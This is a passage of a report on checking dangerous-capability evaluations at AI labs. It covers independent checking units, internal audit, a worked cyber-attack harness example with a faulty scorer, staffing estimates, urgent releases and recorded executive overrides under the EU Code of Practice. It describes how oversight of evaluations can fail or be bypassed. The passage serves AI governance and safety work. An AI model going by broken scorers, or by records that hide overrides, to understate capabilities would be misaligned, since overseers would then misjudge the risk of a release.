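- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one executive who does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board whether the company's methods for managing risk are adequate.

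The checking unit fits best under the executive responsible for support and monitoring. Companies that follow the Code must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The unit needs computing power to rerun evaluations.

Under simpler rules for small and medium-sized companies, one board member can be assigned oversight, and the executive who monitors risk can apparently also run research. At companies of any size, Commitment 8 doesn't give anyone the power to reject an evaluation result, so a company could follow it closely without having anything like a quality unit.

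Companies can also comply with the AI Act without using the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for these models.

A standing unit is most likely to fail by slowly losing its authority. Executives may overrule it, or leave it so short of staff that a queue builds up and people start asking for exceptions. The unit can also become too helpful. If a checker finds a weak scorer and rewrites it, she becomes one of its builders, and someone else has to approve it.

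### The same unit with internal audit behind it

A board of directors can't easily tell whether a checking unit works, because the board's outside members are part-time and depend on what executives tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) argues that AI companies should solve this problem with an internal audit team that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board.

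Schuett bases his proposal on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide up risk management. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line advises and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit. In an AI lab, the people who build and run an evaluation would belong to the first line and the checking unit to the second. Internal audit would examine how well the checking unit does its job.

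Suppose the head of the unit tells the board that the unit approved 45 of last year's 48 results. An auditor picks five of the approvals at random and repeats the checks. In two cases, she finds that the checker signed without opening any transcripts. The board now has good reason to doubt the other 40 approvals, which it couldn't have found in the unit's own report.

The auditors don't approve evaluations, because they would then be auditing their own decisions. They follow a separate plan, so most releases don't have to wait for them. But an audit that finds a serious flaw just before a launch could cause a long delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months.

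Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an audit function. An in-house team can review secret material safely, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it has to receive a lot of sensitive information and may also want to sell the company other services. They think a mixture works best, with the company employing its own chief audit executive and bringing in specialists for particular audits. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo had a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and a largely in-house one by 2024.

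Companies in other industries usually audit their riskiest activities once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major AI model releases, so an annual audit may describe an evaluation harness the lab has already replaced. A quick review of one problem takes six to eight weeks, but its conclusions are less certain.

Internal audit can fail if the auditors look only at documents. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had a risk register and policies for handling incidents, but it hadn't fixed security holes it knew about. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that every harness has a signed approval form without noticing that the scorers are broken. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. When he wrote, he found no public sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function.

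### One approval from protocol to signature

Suppose the imaginary company has repaired its scoring code, built a larger harness with 100 practice servers, and set up a checking unit. Under its rules, a model that breaks into 40 or more servers reaches the alarm threshold, and the company must add safeguards before release.

The builder sends the unit a protocol with three acceptance criteria. The scoring code must accept all 100 correct strings and reject all 100 wrong ones. The test machines must have no internet access. After the run, the checker will reread 20 randomly chosen failures and reject the result if the plausible range for the true score includes 40.

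The checker writes her own tests and finds that one server reveals its string without an attack. The builder fixes the server, and the checker signs the protocol. The runner then tests the model, which passes 36 tasks and fails 64.

The checker reads 20 of the failed attempts from start to finish. In three of them, the model recovered the right string but put quotation marks around it, and the code marked the answer wrong. Nobody had tested the code with quoted answers.

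If the same share of all 64 failures is wrong, about ten of them are really passes. The best estimate of the model's score is therefore

36 + (3/20 × 64) = 45.6, or about 46.

Twenty is a small sample, so the true error rate could be well above or below 15%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%, which gives a score of roughly 38 to 60. However, the score must be at least 39, because the checker has already found three errors. Also allowing for the limited number of failures gives a range of about 39 to 57. Both ranges include 40, so the checker rejects the result.

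The company can find the real number, so she doesn't replace 36 with 46. Two people who didn't write the scoring code read the remaining 44 failures and find six more errors, which brings the score to 45. The builder fixes the code, the runner regrades all 100 attempts, and the new automatic score is also 45. The checker approves this result and keeps the rejected one on file. The company now has to add safeguards.

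This calculation assumes that the code didn't mark any failure as a pass. If six of the original 36 passes were wrong, the true score would be 39, just below the alarm threshold. With a score this close, the checker should read the passes too.

Even a sample of 20 failures with no errors wouldn't have been enough to approve a score of 36. Correcting four wrongly marked failures would raise the score to 40, and a random sample of 20 of the 64 failures would miss all four about 21% of the time. The checker would have to read 33 failures to cut that chance to 5%.

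A checker can read much less if the scorer is badly broken. In the company's original test, 28 of the 48 recorded failures were really passes, so reading five of those 48 at random would have had a 99% chance of exposing the fault. Companies that follow the EU's Code must give the EU's AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That would probably expose a scorer as bad as the original one, but if there were nine errors in 100 attempts, five random examples would include none of them about 62% of the time.

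### How much reviewer time this takes

A lab can estimate how many checkers it needs from a few assumptions:

- A full check of a harness takes 15 working days. The checker spends three on the description and protocol, seven writing new tests and solving sample tasks, three testing the environment, and two on the analysis.
- A review of one result takes five days. Reading 40 transcripts at half an hour each takes half of that time, and the rest goes on deviations, calculations and the written decision.
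- The checker rejects one result in four, and each rejection costs another five days.
- One full-time checker has 200 days a year for this work.

In the table, the large lab tests four models a year on all its harnesses, and the small lab tests two. The safety institute tests ten models, each on four of its eight harnesses. Each harness gets one full check a year.

| Organisation | Harnesses | Results per year | Days of checking | Full-time checkers |
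|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 12 | 48 | 480 | 2.4 |
| Small lab | 3 | 6 | About 83 | 0.4 |
| Safety institute | 8 | 40 | 370 | 1.9 |

These figures depend heavily on reading time. A model may work on one task for hours and leave a transcript that takes two hours to follow. 40 such transcripts take ten days to read instead of two and a half, and the large lab then needs nearly five checkers. An AI model could read the transcripts first and pass the doubtful ones to a person, but then somebody has to check the AI reader. Gomez and colleagues mention this danger of an "infinite regress" in automated auditing.

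The estimate may still be too low. Gomez and colleagues' illustrative audit plan allows 100 days for a company's hacking evaluations, whereas the large lab above spends 40 days a year on each harness. An audit involves more work, including interviews with the evaluators, but at 100 days per harness, the large lab would need six people.

Checking still takes much less work than the evaluation itself. The Code suggests at least 20 business days to prepare, run and analyse most evaluations. If four people work on one for that long, they spend 80 person-days, and a full check of the harness adds 19%. The Code also requires engineering support for finding and fixing bugs that artificially lower a model's score, so companies that follow it should already be paying for some of this work.

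### Urgent releases

Managers will sometimes say that a release can't wait. A lab can prepare for this by getting new harnesses approved in advance, since checking them causes most of the delay. It then needs only the one-week review of the result, which extra readers could probably shorten to three or four days.

If even that takes too long, the unit can approve a smaller release, for example to 50 known customers for two weeks, while it finishes the check. The approval should list the missing steps and expire on a fixed date, or the temporary approval may well become permanent. An update that strengthens a safeguard is a better reason to hurry than a competitor's launch, because delaying the update would leave a known danger in place.

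The Code lets a company send the AI Office its full report on a model up to 15 business days after the normal deadline, if the office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but this report doesn't have to include the detailed evaluation results. The company still has to complete its full risk assessment before the release.

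The Code also lets a company skip the outside evaluation for minor updates if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks. A lab could adopt a similar rule and rely on its earlier approval, but only if it trusts the scorers, because a scorer that rejects correct answers could make a more dangerous model look no more capable than the old one.

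### When executives overrule the checker

Unlike managers in a drug plant, AI executives can usually overrule a checker, and if a company pretends they can't, overrides may go unrecorded. A sensible rule would let the chief executive release a model without a valid result, but not declare a rejected result valid.

The chief executive should have to sign a record that contains:

- the rejected result and the checker's objections in her own words;
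- the reasons for going ahead;
- any safeguards meant to make up for the missing evidence;
- the date by which the company will have a valid result.

The record should go to the board's risk committee before the release. Suppose the chief executive launches the model from the worked example while people are still rereading the failures. The record would show that the score was at least 39 and probably about 46, against a threshold of 40. If the final count is 45, the directors can still judge the decision by what the chief executive knew at the time.

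An override should be recorded in several places under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company must describe in its report on a model how it decided to go ahead. It must also keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessment and show it to the AI Office on request. At least once a year, it must assess whether it followed its own safety framework and list any departures and the reasons for them.

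If a company's framework left out the checking unit, overruling the unit would break no written rule, and the company could keep the override off that yearly list. The framework should therefore forbid anyone from relying on a result that the unit has rejected.

Internal auditors can test whether the records are complete. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for releases that went ahead despite documented safety concerns, and for cases where the framework stopped or changed a decision. They also suggest checking that the company released the version of the model it tested. If no overrides are on file, the auditors should ask the checkers privately whether any occurred.

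Checkers need to be able to report what they find without fear of losing their jobs. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, partly because sensitive information would stay inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want strong protection for whistleblowers and note that many of their proposals for outside audits depend on or would benefit from it.

### Checkers who know too little and builders who relax

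A checker who doesn't understand an evaluation harness may approve anything that looks professional. The Code lists suitable qualifications for people who run evaluations, such as three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used evaluation method. A lab could require at least one person on each check to meet the same standard.

People who know both AI and auditing are hard to find. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues point out that staff who move from technical teams may need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they recently helped design. Keeping a good engineer away from all checking for a year would be wasteful in such a small field, so the lab can let her start at once on evaluation harnesses she never worked on.

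The unit can also hire a specialist for the part it doesn't understand, while keeping the final decision. If it can't find one, it should approve a narrower claim. For example, it could approve the scoring code and test environment of a biology harness, and state that no biologist had reviewed the answer key. Auditors do something similar when they give only "limited assurance" because they couldn't see enough evidence for a firmer conclusion.

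Builders may also become careless because they know someone will check their work. Suppose careful builders catch 80 out of 100 faults and the checker catches half of the rest, so that 10 get through. If the builders relax and catch only 60, the checker receives 40 faults and 20 get through, the same number as with careful builders and no checker. These numbers are invented, and it isn't clear how strong the effect is in AI evaluation.

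The unit can reduce the danger by refusing to start until the builders hand in their own test results. When it finds a serious fault, it can send the harness back immediately instead of listing the other faults, so that the builders have to check it again themselves.

The lab should also count the faults that checkers find in each first submission. A rising number could mean the builders are getting careless or the checkers are getting better. Planting a few known faults every few months would help the lab tell which.

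### Which design suits which organisation

The recommendations here are a judgement based on each design's estimated costs and likely failures. They don't come from Schuett, Gomez and colleagues or the EU's Code.

A large lab should have a standing quality unit backed by internal audit. The lab has strong commercial reasons to overrule a checker, and even six checkers are a small expense for a company with thousands of employees. It should set up the unit first, because the auditors would otherwise have no approvals to examine. It can hire an outside firm for the early audits.

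A small lab should name a reviewer for every evaluation it uses in a release decision. It doesn't have enough work for a separate unit, but ten evaluators could split 83 days of checking, about eight days each. For the one or two evaluations that matter most, such as a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the lab should also bring in a reviewer from another organisation.

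A safety institute should exchange reviewers with institutes in other countries. It has no model to sell, so it should worry less about pressure to launch than about what its own staff overlook, which outsiders are more likely to notice. Visitors could do the full checks of harnesses, about 120 days of work a year in the estimate above, while colleagues from other teams review individual results. The institute's director should agree in advance not to publish a result that the reviewer has rejected. If a government won't let foreign visitors see a harness because it contains classified information, the institute should name a reviewer of its own who has security clearance and didn't help build the harness.
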